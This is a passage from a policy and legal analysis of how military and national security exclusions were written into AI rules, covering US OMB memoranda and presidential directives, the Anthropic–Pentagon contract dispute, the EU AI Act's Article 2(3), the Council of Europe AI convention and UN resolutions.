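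Courts read the categories broadly. In *Cyberchron Corporation v. United States* (1989), the Federal Circuit held that equipment that fitted one category was exempt even if it also had non-military uses. A year later, it held that a set of programming tools counted as an integral part of a weapon because some of the software would end up on chips inside missile-defence systems.

Congress abolished GSA's central authority over computer purchases in 1996, so there was nothing left to be exempt from. But the *Information Technology Management Reform Act of 1996* (1996), better known as part of the Clinger-Cohen Act, kept the exemption's five categories as the definition of a "national security system". It also extended them from Defense Department purchases to any system the federal government operates. The act excused these systems from most of its new management rules, but agencies still had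 to measure their performance and account for their finances, and had to apply the rules on investment planning "to the extent practicable".

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) then set security rules for government computers. According to *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003), the act's definition of a national security system combined the Warner Amendment's categories with an earlier law's treatment of classified systems. The definition also covered systems that contractors run for an agency. In its report, a House committee described the definition as reflecting "longstanding statutory treatment". Congress re-enacted it in 2014, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) still contains the five categories in nearly their original words.

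Adding classified systems extended the exclusion to some routine business software. In 1982 GAO had concluded that an intelligence agency's routine financial software would stay under the civilian rules. Under the 2002 definition, that software falls outside them if the agency keeps the system classified at all times, because the exception for routine business uses now limits only the fifth category.

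A separate category was easier to justify in information security than in purchasing, because defence and intelligence agencies wrote their own security standards, partly through an interagency body, the Committee on National Security Systems. Systems excluded from the civilian rules therefore still had to meet security requirements, some of which were stricter than the civilian ones.

### The AI rules take over the definition

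President Trump's Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, set principles for federal agencies' use of AI and required them to list their AI systems. It exempted AI in defence or national security systems, as defined in FISMA or determined by the agency. The stated reason was that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had adopted their own AI principles earlier that year.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to write binding guidance. The order excluded AI used as a component of a national security system from the initial guidance and requested a separate memorandum on it. OMB's M-24-10 followed in March 2024 with the same exclusion. It explained that other policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, governed the excluded systems. That directive does not cover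 cyber operations, so an autonomous cyber tool on a classified military network fell outside both the directive and M-24-10.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 that April. The new memorandum merged two categories of risky AI into one, called "high-impact" AI, and put more stress on rapid adoption. It kept the exclusion for national security systems.

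If a benefits agency uses a language model to recommend which disability claims to reject, the model is high-impact AI under M-25-21 because its output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects someone's life. The agency has to test the model before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and train the staff who rely on it. A claimant must have access to human review and a way to appeal where appropriate. The agency also lists the system in a public inventory, and it must stop using the model if it can't meet the minimum practices and has no waiver.

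An intelligence agency then runs the same model on a classified network to recommend which people its analysts should investigate. M-25-21 requires none of these steps for this use. The Constitution, surveillance law and the agency's internal rules still apply, and inspectors general and congressional committees can ask questions. But a person the model wrongly flags will probably never find out, and so won't appeal.

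Much civilian AI also falls outside the stricter duties. The government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Such a hiring tool is still covered by M-25-21, and it becomes high-impact if an agency starts to let it decide. But gaining more influence over decisions doesn't make a national security system high-impact under M-25-21.

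### The rules for the other side of the line

The separate memorandum, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), was issued in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* presented it as fulfilling the 2023 order, with particular attention to national security systems. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), an accompanying framework banned some uses, named high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. One ban covered removing humans from decisions on using nuclear weapons.

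The framework's structure resembled M-24-10's quite closely. It evidently treated impact assessments, testing and human oversight as workable for intelligence and military AI, with adjustments. That counts against the idea that national security AI is too different for the civilian approach. It also shows that the 2023 exclusion was partly a division of labour, with civilian and national security rules both existing for about a year and a half.

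On 5 June 2026 Trump's NSPM-11, which also called for a rewrite of the autonomous weapons directive, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that NSPM-11 had no comparable framework for protecting rights.

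NSPM-11 did order a replacement, giving the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB's director 90 days to issue a policy for AI in national security systems, including requirements for implementation and reporting. Under the White House text, the policy "should maximize consistency" with civilian requirements such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". This makes the civilian rules the starting point and seems to call for a reason to depart from them. But the people who write the policy also decide what is appropriate, and they need not publish their reasons.

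The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public version, although the government may have issued one privately. NSPM-11 had cancelled the old guidance without waiting for the new policy, so from June the excluded systems were subject only to general presidential principles and whatever rules individual agencies kept.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who helped present the 2023 weapons directive, was less troubled by the memorandum's text. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he found more continuity than change, especially on keeping commanders accountable. He doubted whether this White House would carry it out. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly described the civil liberties language as strong but pointed out that the memorandum created no dedicated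 body or reporting duty to enforce it.

### Suppliers write their own limits

A company that sells AI to the government can also set limits in its contract. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It insisted that the models not be used in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes".

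Negotiations failed, and in February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the department to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

The exclusion in the civilian rules does not fully explain the dispute. M-25-21 bans neither of the uses Anthropic objected to, so extending it to the Pentagon would have required testing and impact assessments but prohibited neither use. NSM-25 and its framework were also still formally in force in February. Anthropic was asking for a firm ban on these uses even where they were lawful, which no public AI rule, civilian or national security, had imposed.

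The argument for letting a supplier do this is that it knows where its model fails and shouldn't have to sell the model for work it considers unsafe. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, as the fate of NSM-25 soon showed, but it can't change a signed contract without the supplier's agreement. A contract was therefore a more durable safeguard than policy, at least until the Pentagon demanded new terms.

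The Pentagon's case is also substantial. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither has the same power over a company's executives. Troops who rely on a system also need to know that the vendor won't disable it during an operation because it disapproves. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold one of two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

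A month earlier, a federal judge in California had ruled the opposite way on the other designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful security threat in Anthropic's products and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation". The two designations rested on different laws, so both rulings can stand, and neither settled which military uses of AI ought to be off limits. After the September decision, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

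NSPM-11 sided with the Pentagon while the litigation was still pending. Its policy is that no company should be able to block, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The clause also covers subcontractors, and waivers can last at most a year. The White House identified the systems concerned by referring to the federal information security law, including its section on national security systems. The definition of those systems, which once exempted the Pentagon from GSA's purchasing rules, now helps determine where a supplier can lose its contracts because of the restrictions it imposes.

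The clause's scope is less clear. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) read it as ordering termination for companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. But a vendor with a hidden off switch poses a different problem from one whose customer has openly promised not to use a model for surveillance. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, made much the same distinction in Nguyen and Horowitz. He thought NSPM-11 had settled who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do, and he wanted Congress to set those limits. Horowitz asked how the country would benefit from losing access to a leading AI company's technology. The Pentagon had found other suppliers by then, announcing agreements in May with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

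### Did anyone argue for the line again?

Congress kept the definition in 1996 after abolishing the rule it had limited, and in 2025 OMB carried it over from a Democratic administration's memorandum to a Republican one's. The AI rules justified the exclusion on the grounds that other policies covered the excluded systems. That explains why OMB might leave national security to someone else, but not why the boundary should follow the five categories of 1981 plus classification. No public document appears to show officials comparing that boundary with alternatives for AI.

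The later texts certainly copied the definition, since they openly cite or reuse it. The definition has also spread to other fields. For example, section 3252 of title 10, one of the statutes that lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers, applies to national security systems as the information security law defines them.

The justification has changed several times. In 1981 it was delays in buying computers. By 2002 a House committee could point to the definition's long history, which is close to a textbook symptom of hardening. The 2020 order relied on the existence of separate AI principles, and NSPM-11 stresses speed and the chain of command. Some of these later reasons for treating military AI differently are sound, but they were added after the line was drawn.

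Secrecy is probably the strongest defence of the line, since an agency that published a list of its surveillance models would help the people it was watching. But this supports a narrower exemption, from publication and perhaps from notifying individuals. An agency can still test a classified model in a classified laboratory. Lack of legal authority does not explain the exclusion either, because the president commands the agencies on both sides of the line, and NSM-25 and NSPM-11 both contain orders to the excluded ones.

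The categories are an odd fit for AI risk because they sort systems by mission and secrecy. Unclassified software that schedules deliveries to an army base stays under the civilian rules, while software that helps choose whom to watch or attack is exempt. That made some sense when the concern was delay, since a late payroll computer does less military damage than a late targeting computer. But if the concern is what happens when the software is wrong, the civilian rules exempt the most dangerous uses.

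Government bodies have also been organized around the definition. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered the re-establishment of the Committee on National Security Systems and named the NSA's director as national manager for these systems. The committee and the NSA's role are both much older than the AI rules, so the AI exclusion didn't create them. To draw a different line for AI, officials would have had to divide responsibilities that these bodies already held, and citing the existing definition avoided that.

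Unlike Paul Scharre, who made such an admission about cyber operations, no drafter has admitted to choosing the definition for convenience, so the motive in 2020 is an inference. The definition itself shows all four signs, although the institutional one is weaker for its use in AI rules. Pressure from the defence and intelligence agencies, which had reasons to prefer their own rules, may explain part of this. But they didn't need to argue publicly for the boundary at each revision, because each new rule already included it.

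## 2020 to 2026: the European Union leaves out military and national security uses

Successive US AI rules repeated the exclusion of national security systems with almost no recorded debate. The European Union's equivalent exclusion is much better documented because negotiators fought over it for two years.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring. It also requires testing, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses, which include face recognition and hiring. Article 2(3) excludes AI for military, defence and national security purposes from the entire Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, then had to agree on the same wording.

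### How the clause grew

The exclusion began as one sentence in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The paper set out options for a future law but did not address "the development and use of AI for military purposes". The Commission gave no reason. It said in a footnote that it wanted AI projects under the European Defence Fund synchronised with civilian programmes, so it didn't regard military AI as an unrelated technology.

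The wording then changed at most stages of the negotiation:

| Stage | What the clause left out |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" |
| Slovenian compromise, November 2021 | AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes" |
| Council position, December 2022 | AI systems sold or used for activities outside EU law and, in any event, for military, defence or national security activities, whoever carries them out |
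| Parliament position, June 2023 | The Commission's wording, with no mention of national security |
| Final Article 2(3), 2024 | AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the activity |

The exclusion in the Commission's 2021 version was narrower than it looks, because a recital limited it to uses under the "exclusive remit" of the Common Foreign and Security Policy, the part of the EU treaties that covers diplomacy and joint missions abroad. An army's use of face recognition at home, under purely national command, might well have stayed under the Act. It is hard to be sure, because that part of the treaties never defines "military purposes". ECNL, a centre for non-profit law in The Hague, pointed this out in its *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* in March 2022.

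Slovenia held the Council's presidency in late 2021, so its officials were in charge of the draft. Eighteen governments had sent them written comments. The Slovenian text of 29 November, issued as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added national security to the exemption and removed the exemption's limit to the foreign and security policy. It also gave a new reason for exempting the military, which was that international law was the better framework. The published documents don't show which governments had asked for these changes.

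Officials presented the addition of national security as a clarification. Their progress report of 22 November, also issued as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains each member state's sole responsibility. (The report cited the wrong treaty.)

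Leaked minutes of meetings between EU governments' ambassadors in Brussels show that France pressed hardest to exclude security and defence (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*). On 18 November 2022 the French representative insisted that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. Together the nine countries have over 40% of the EU's population, and four or more governments representing over 35% can block a law in the Council. Parliament therefore had good reason to take the demand seriously.

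The ambassadors settled the Council's position the same day, and ministers adopted it unanimously on 6 December. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemptions to "the will of a number of Member States". The new wording was much broader than Slovenia's. It added defence, dropped "exclusively", and applied regardless of what type of entity carried out the activity, so it covered private companies as well as armies and intelligence services.

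Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, traced the phrase about entities to the Council's early 2021 position on a bill about privacy in electronic communications, where it appears almost word for word. Governments wrote that text a few months after losing two court cases over the duties of private phone companies. The Commission gave up on the privacy bill in 2025, after the exclusion had become law in the AI Act.

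Parliament's position of June 2023 did not exclude national security, and talks on the Act's scope on 2 and 3 October ended without agreement. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed two softer versions of the exclusion in a note of 17 October, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). One stated only that the Act was without prejudice to member states' responsibility for defence and national security, "in line with EU law". The other kept the exclusion for defence but used more flexible wording on national security from the Data Act, a law on access to data. Under that option, the recitals could also have mentioned the relevant court rulings. Either version would probably have left courts more room to decide whether a particular security use fell outside the Act.

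The final article, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, opens with a sentence protecting member states' competences, modelled on the Data Act, and then excludes the systems outright. Parliament got the word "exclusively" back, but the recital doesn't mention the court rulings. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it", a Parliament source told Maggiore and colleagues.

Whether the exclusion counts as expedient depends on the side. France and its allies wanted it for its own sake, while Parliament more likely accepted it to get a law passed. The Spanish presidency was eager to finish before the 2024 European elections, and an official who was there recalled exhausted negotiators turning to the Act's bans at six in the morning.

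### International law as the better framework for armies

*Recital 24*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the reasons for Article 2(3). The main reason for excluding military and defence uses is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. The recital also cites Article 4(2) as a reason for this exclusion.

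For lethal force, the argument from international law is a good one. The law of armed conflict regulates whom soldiers may attack and how much harm to civilians they may risk, and the AI Act addresses neither. All EU countries have also joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges them to review whether new weapons would be lawful. If the Act covered a missile, assessors would check its targeting software against criteria written for products like hiring tools and medical devices.

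The argument is much weaker for everything else an army does. Most of the law of armed conflict applies only during armed conflict, but armies also recruit staff, guard bases and help after floods. ECNL asked whether face recognition by soldiers on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would have a "military purpose". If so, the AI Act doesn't apply, and neither does most of the law of armed conflict unless there is an armed conflict. Human rights law still applies, but it doesn't prescribe accuracy tests or technical documentation.

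The law of armed conflict binds states and those who fight, while much of the AI Act binds the companies that make and sell AI. The review of new weapons is the closest equivalent to a product rule, but it doesn't cover ordinary administrative software, and governments rarely publish the results. A company that sells an army a program for ranking job applicants has no comparable duty under international law.

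The American definition is narrower in this respect, because it has an exception for routine, unclassified business systems. Article 2(3) has no such exception, although a court might hold that ranking applicants for an army's office jobs is not a military purpose.

The argument from international law also came late. The Commission left military AI out of its white paper without giving a reason, then justified the exclusion in 2021 by citing the EU's foreign and security policy. International law first appeared in the Slovenian draft seven months later. The Commission may have thought the point too obvious to write down. But a drafter who began with international law would probably have exempted weapons and combat first, and then asked which other military systems that law covers.

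### What "sole responsibility" covers

Recital 24 justifies the national security exclusion by citing Article 4(2), along with the "operational needs" of security work and the special national rules that govern it. The treaty has made national security the sole responsibility of member states since 2009, and the EU's 2016 data protection law already excluded it. The competence argument therefore predates the AI Act, and it is a very clear reason of principle because it concerns the EU's authority to legislate.

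The dispute is over how wide an exclusion it supports. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed this in two judgments on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British rules that made phone and internet companies pass bulk communications data to intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to retain data about their customers' communications. Several governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the purpose was national security.

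The Court disagreed. It said in *La Quadrature du Net*, in a passage ECNL quoted, that a national security purpose on its own "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The EU's rules on telecoms privacy apply when a state makes companies handle the data, but not when it intercepts communications itself without imposing duties on companies.

The Court still accepted that a serious threat to national security could justify keeping everyone's data for a limited time. But as Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* explains, a state must meet certain conditions before using that justification. The Court thus applied EU law to the phone companies while making room in it for security, and the AI Act could have taken the same approach.

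Article 2(3) does nearly the reverse, since it also exempts companies. Vogiatzoglou writes that this arguably contradicts the judgments, and that the judgments prevail because they have the same rank as the treaties. If so, a future ruling could narrow the exclusion.

The governments can reasonably reply that the 2020 judgments interpreted a privacy law that already imposed duties on phone companies, and that they do not oblige the EU to regulate security AI in a new law. Intelligence services also buy much of their technology, so if EU law applied whenever they hired a contractor, each purchase would reduce the states' sole responsibility for national security. Finally, an inspector who examined a surveillance system might learn and leak what it cannot detect.

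The point about the earlier privacy law is probably right, so a court may well uphold Article 2(3). But the same point undermines the recital, because if the EU could have regulated companies that sell AI to intelligence services, a lack of competence doesn't explain why the exclusion covers them. As in the American case, secrecy supports only a narrower exemption, such as the one for police systems, which the Act lists in a non-public section of its register.

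EU law applies to some military activities. In July 2021, two weeks into Slovenia's presidency, the Court ruled on a Slovenian soldier's claim over pay for guard duty. It held that EU working-time rules cover soldiers during some ordinary duties, but not during operations or operational training. This shows that judges can separate an army's core functions from its routine ones under the same treaty article. No public document links the ruling to Slovenia's amendments four months later.

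The record is consistent with an exclusion that began on principle and grew wider for other reasons. Article 4(2) is a good reason for the EU not to tell an intelligence service whom to watch, but a much weaker reason to free a private supplier from the duty to test its product. In 2022 ECNL, supported by digital rights groups, proposed a narrower clause. It would have exempted operations by military forces under the EU's foreign and security policy, and made any exemption for national security subject to EU law. The proposal's weakness was that it tied the military exemption to EU missions, although most military activity is national.

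### A face-recognition system changes hands

Suppose a company builds a system that compares faces on live video with a watch list. An army buys it, lends it to the border police, and later agrees to its sale to a city. All this happens after the Act's duties for high-risk systems have started, which for this kind of system has been delayed until December 2027.

As long as the company sells the system only to the army, for military use, the Act does not apply to the company or the army. The company does not have to give regulators records on its training data, and the Act does not require anyone to check whether the system makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups. The ministry and the company judge for themselves whether the purpose is exclusively military, and they don't have to notify anyone. If the company also offered the system to police forces from the start, it would have to make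 the system comply with the Act, but the army's use would remain exempt.

The army then lends the system to the border police for three months. Under Recital 24, even temporary use for law enforcement or public security brings a system under the Act, and the organisation using it should make sure that it complies. The police therefore need technical documentation that the Act didn't require for military use. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* describes why compliance may be difficult. Military developers may have trained the system on classified images or on pictures of people who never consented, and it will not have gone through a conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. The police can't lawfully use the system unless they fill these gaps.

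If officers also take the cameras to a railway station and search the crowd live, that use is covered by one of the Act's bans. The Act allows law enforcement to use live face recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack, and normally only after a judge or an independent authority has approved it.

The interior ministry can instead declare the operation a matter of national security. If the declaration is correct and the AI is used exclusively for that purpose, the police need neither the documentation nor the approval. The ministry decides first, but the authority that supervises police use of AI could dispute the decision if it found out, and a national court could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

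In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including from activities such as terrorism that could seriously destabilise a country. It treated the general risk of unrest or serious crime as public security, which the Act still covers. On that definition, routine migration control should not count as national security, but a search for people planning an imminent attack probably would. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply the distinction when a company puts a system on the market, because the same threat may be acute one month and chronic the next.

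Past practice gives some reason to worry about who makes the first decision. ECNL cited the spyware Pegasus, which customers nominally used for national security but allegedly also used, and abused, in ordinary law enforcement. In *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation*, ECNL reviewed court decisions and found that states easily stretch the definition of national security to avoid scrutiny. ECNL has a stake in that finding because it campaigns against the exclusion, but governments have published little that would allow an independent check.

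Finally, the company sells the system to a city that wants to find banned passengers on its metro. The Act now applies in full, despite the system's military origin. The company must complete the assessment before selling the system, the city must study the effects on people's rights before using it, and a national regulator can order either of them to stop.

A month later, an intelligence service asks the city to run the service's own list through the same cameras. Under the recital, a civilian product used for national security falls outside the Act for that use, whether or not it has been modified. The Act therefore doesn't apply to this search, even though the software and control room are the same and the operators may be too. EU data protection law may well still apply, because the city's involvement matters under the 2020 judgments. National constitutions and the European Convention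 on Human Rights still apply.

The example supports Vogiatzoglou's view that the exclusion may affect suppliers less than its critics fear. A company that wants to sell to both police and intelligence services must either meet the Act's requirements or maintain two versions, and a separate market for intelligence services may not be profitable. She suggests that the exclusion could be more of a "power play" than a rule anyone uses.

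That seems plausible for the rules on building and selling AI, but less so for the rules on using it. A system can meet every technical requirement and still be used for something the Act bans. In *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), a guest article for the digital rights network EDRi, ECNL warned that states could "recycle" banned systems for national security. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act doesn't make a practice legal, since national constitutional law still protects people. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the ethics of AI in Brussels, replied in the same article that such protections mostly take effect after the violation.

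### The 2026 amendments and the review clause

Lawmakers reopened the Act less than two years after it entered into force, through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus that was meant to simplify the rules. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reported 226 pages of comments from national governments in February 2026. The text that Parliament approved on 16 June, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), rewrote two paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one. It left Article 2(3) unchanged, though a government or a member of Parliament may have asked to reopen it.

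The Omnibus shows how the same lawmakers treat other fields that have their own rules. They exempted machinery from direct application of most of the Act, but ordered the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For certain other products, the new paragraph of Article 2 allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's duties only where another EU law gives equal or better protection. Recital 24 calls international law "more appropriate" for military AI, but nobody has to show that international law protects people equally well, or fill the gaps if it doesn't.

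The EU could not copy this arrangement fully because, under the treaties, it can't write rules for a national army's operations. But it could have made the exemption for private suppliers depend on national testing rules of a similar standard.

Under Article 112, the Act's review clause, the Commission must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, and it may propose amendments. Those evaluations could cover the exclusion in Article 2(3). However, the exclusion isn't among the specific subjects that Article 112 lists for review, which include the bans, the high-risk uses and the system of enforcement.

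Regular review may make a provision easier to change. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the bans every year, and the Omnibus cited that duty when it added bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Public anger about such images would probably have led to a ban anyway, but the review duty gave lawmakers an established way to add one. Anyone who wants to narrow Article 2(3) would have to raise the subject without a scheduled review, then persuade a Council whose members fought to include it.

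### An early reading of the four signs

Article 2(3) has survived one revision without public argument. This is weak evidence that the exclusion has become a lasting boundary, because many of the governments and officials who settled the question in 2023 were still in place in 2026 and had little reason to reopen it. The evaluation due in 2029 will be a better test, especially if the Commission proposes amendments and nobody questions the exclusion.

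The AI Act's phrase about entities was copied from the privacy bill, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which many of the same governments negotiated, also excludes national security. But these governments knew what they wanted and asked for it each time, which suggests they acted out of interest more than habit.

The national security exclusion fails this test because its justification has not changed since the wording first appeared in November 2021. The justification for the military exclusion did change, from the EU's foreign and security policy to international law. But this happened during drafting, and the newer reason was on record when the Act became law, so the change is only partial evidence.

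For institutions too, the order of events points away from hardening. France has allowed its intelligence services to analyse communications data with algorithms since 2015, nine years before the Act. eucrim's *Secretive Security AI Agenda Sparks Concern Over Civil Liberties* reports that European governments are expanding "security AI" largely out of public view. But most of those projects concern policing and migration, which the Act still covers, with many exceptions. A company that built products only for the exempt market would be better evidence of hardening, but no example has been well documented yet.

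For now, interest-group pressure explains the breadth of the exclusion better than hardening does. The governments defending it are identifiable and have a strong motive, and they have had to argue for it within the last four years.

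## 2022 to 2026: the military exclusion spreads to treaties, UN bodies and national laws

While EU governments were arguing over the AI Act's military exclusion, they were negotiating an AI treaty at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The treaty, which ministers adopted on 17 May 2024, excludes defence and lets countries exclude national security. Three UN texts and several national laws have similar exclusions. The drafters may have copied one another or had separate reasons for the exclusions.

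### Two exclusions in the Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on AI requires the countries that join it to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must assess risks and offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated.

Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention. Countries can choose whether to apply the convention to national security, but they must still follow international law and respect democratic processes there. For example, the convention doesn't apply when an army uses face recognition to guard a base. If an intelligence service uses the same system, its government can choose whether to apply the convention, which does apply when police use the system in an ordinary criminal investigation.

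The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) limits the national security exclusion to activities that actually relate to national security. The convention still covers the other uses of dual-use systems, which can serve both civilian and military or security purposes. This is narrower than the "blanket exemption" that *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticised. But the conditions on the exclusion mostly repeat governments' existing duties under human rights treaties, so they add little protection.

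The drafters gave a reason only for the defence exclusion. They took its wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute of 1949, which puts national defence outside the organisation's scope. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that the treaty's scope makes sense only in light of the organisation that negotiated it. The limit on the organisation's authority is a principled reason, and it predates the first AI rule in the United States with a similar defence exclusion by 71 years.

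It is less clear that the Statute required such a complete exclusion. The Council of Europe's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, applies to soldiers. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had failed to investigate properly how its troops killed civilians in Iraq. A 2018 protocol to the organisation's data protection convention also covers defence and national security, but lets governments make exceptions to particular duties. The AI drafters could have followed that model. Rules on how an army tests its software are arguably closer to defence policy than a right to life is, but that would support exempting armies only from the testing duties.

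The explanatory report gives no comparable reason for the national security exclusion and does not name the governments that wanted it. The European Commission's proposal for the EU to sign the convention, published by EU Monitor, also bases only the defence exclusion on the Statute.

The timing suggests some influence from the AI Act. On 18 December 2023, the Council of Europe (2023) published the draft that was to be the basis for the final round of talks. Governments had still reserved their positions on every provision. EU negotiators had agreed the AI Act ten days earlier, so they entered that round with a national security exclusion already settled within the EU. The convention's drafters listed the AI Act among the texts they had taken into account, and wrote that the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entities" involved, which is nearly the AI Act's wording.

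But eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe negotiated alongside the EU, including the United States, which had been excluding national security systems from its own AI rules since 2020. The drafters also departed from the AI Act, which covers military, defence and national security uses in a single clause. They separated defence from national security and made one of the two exclusions optional, so if they copied the Act, they did so selectively.

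### "The non-military domain" at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States sponsored it, 123 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly approved it without a vote, according to PBS News' *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024). The resolution calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and defines these, for its own purposes, as systems "in the non-military domain". The exclusion is part of the definition, as in the reworded clause 1 of the imaginary AI Testing Act.

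American officials negotiated the text for three months, in more than 40 hours of meetings. Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution to Safely Develop AI* (2024) quotes a senior official describing "lots of heated conversations" with countries including Russia and China. In that account, the official does not say who wanted military AI left out. The United States led the drafting, so it must at least have accepted the limit.

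Six months later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that they also limited to the non-military domain. The compact called for two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on how to govern it. Negotiators spent the first eight months of 2025 writing the terms of reference for both.

The military exclusion grew across the published drafts. In February, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarised what governments had asked for in two rounds of consultation, and it contained no military exclusion. The panel was to study AI's risks "across multiple disciplines" and give early warnings. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), which CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) dates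 to 4 June, used the phrase "non-military domain", but only to describe the compact.

*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, nevertheless read the phrase as a limit on the new bodies and warned on 17 June that it could exclude many dual-use systems. In the third revision, which the United Nations posted on 24 June, negotiators removed the doubt by stating that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) called this an explicit clarification. The fourth revision, posted on 17 July, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", so in about six weeks a description of an earlier agreement had become a restriction on what the Panel's 40 scientists may study.

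The UN General Assembly adopted that wording on 26 August in its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The drafts are unsigned and do not show which government, if any, proposed the change. In June, China and the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, had refused to support the text as it stood. Global Partners Digital reported that they wanted more help for developing countries and a more central role for governments. The timing of their refusal does not show that they had asked for the military exclusion.

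The drafters gave no reason for the exclusion either. Governments may have wanted, on principle, to keep military AI in the First Committee, where the General Assembly sends disarmament questions. The voting record suggests a more expedient reason. All 193 members let the civilian resolution of March 2024 pass, whereas resolutions on military AI have always drawn votes against. Sponsors who wanted unanimity therefore had good reason to leave military AI out.

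The limit is awkward for a scientific body because many findings about AI apply to both civilian and military uses. Suppose the panel reviews research on how well language models find flaws in software. It can report that hospitals use these models to repair their systems and that criminals use them to break in. If it adds that an army's hackers use them in the same way, it has arguably exceeded the limit. A confident panel might describe the capability and leave readers to work out the military use. A more cautious one might avoid research in which civilian and military uses are hard to separate, which probably includes some of the most important work on risk.

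The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because the panel summarises existing research and armies publish little of theirs. But the limit also applies to the military research that is published.

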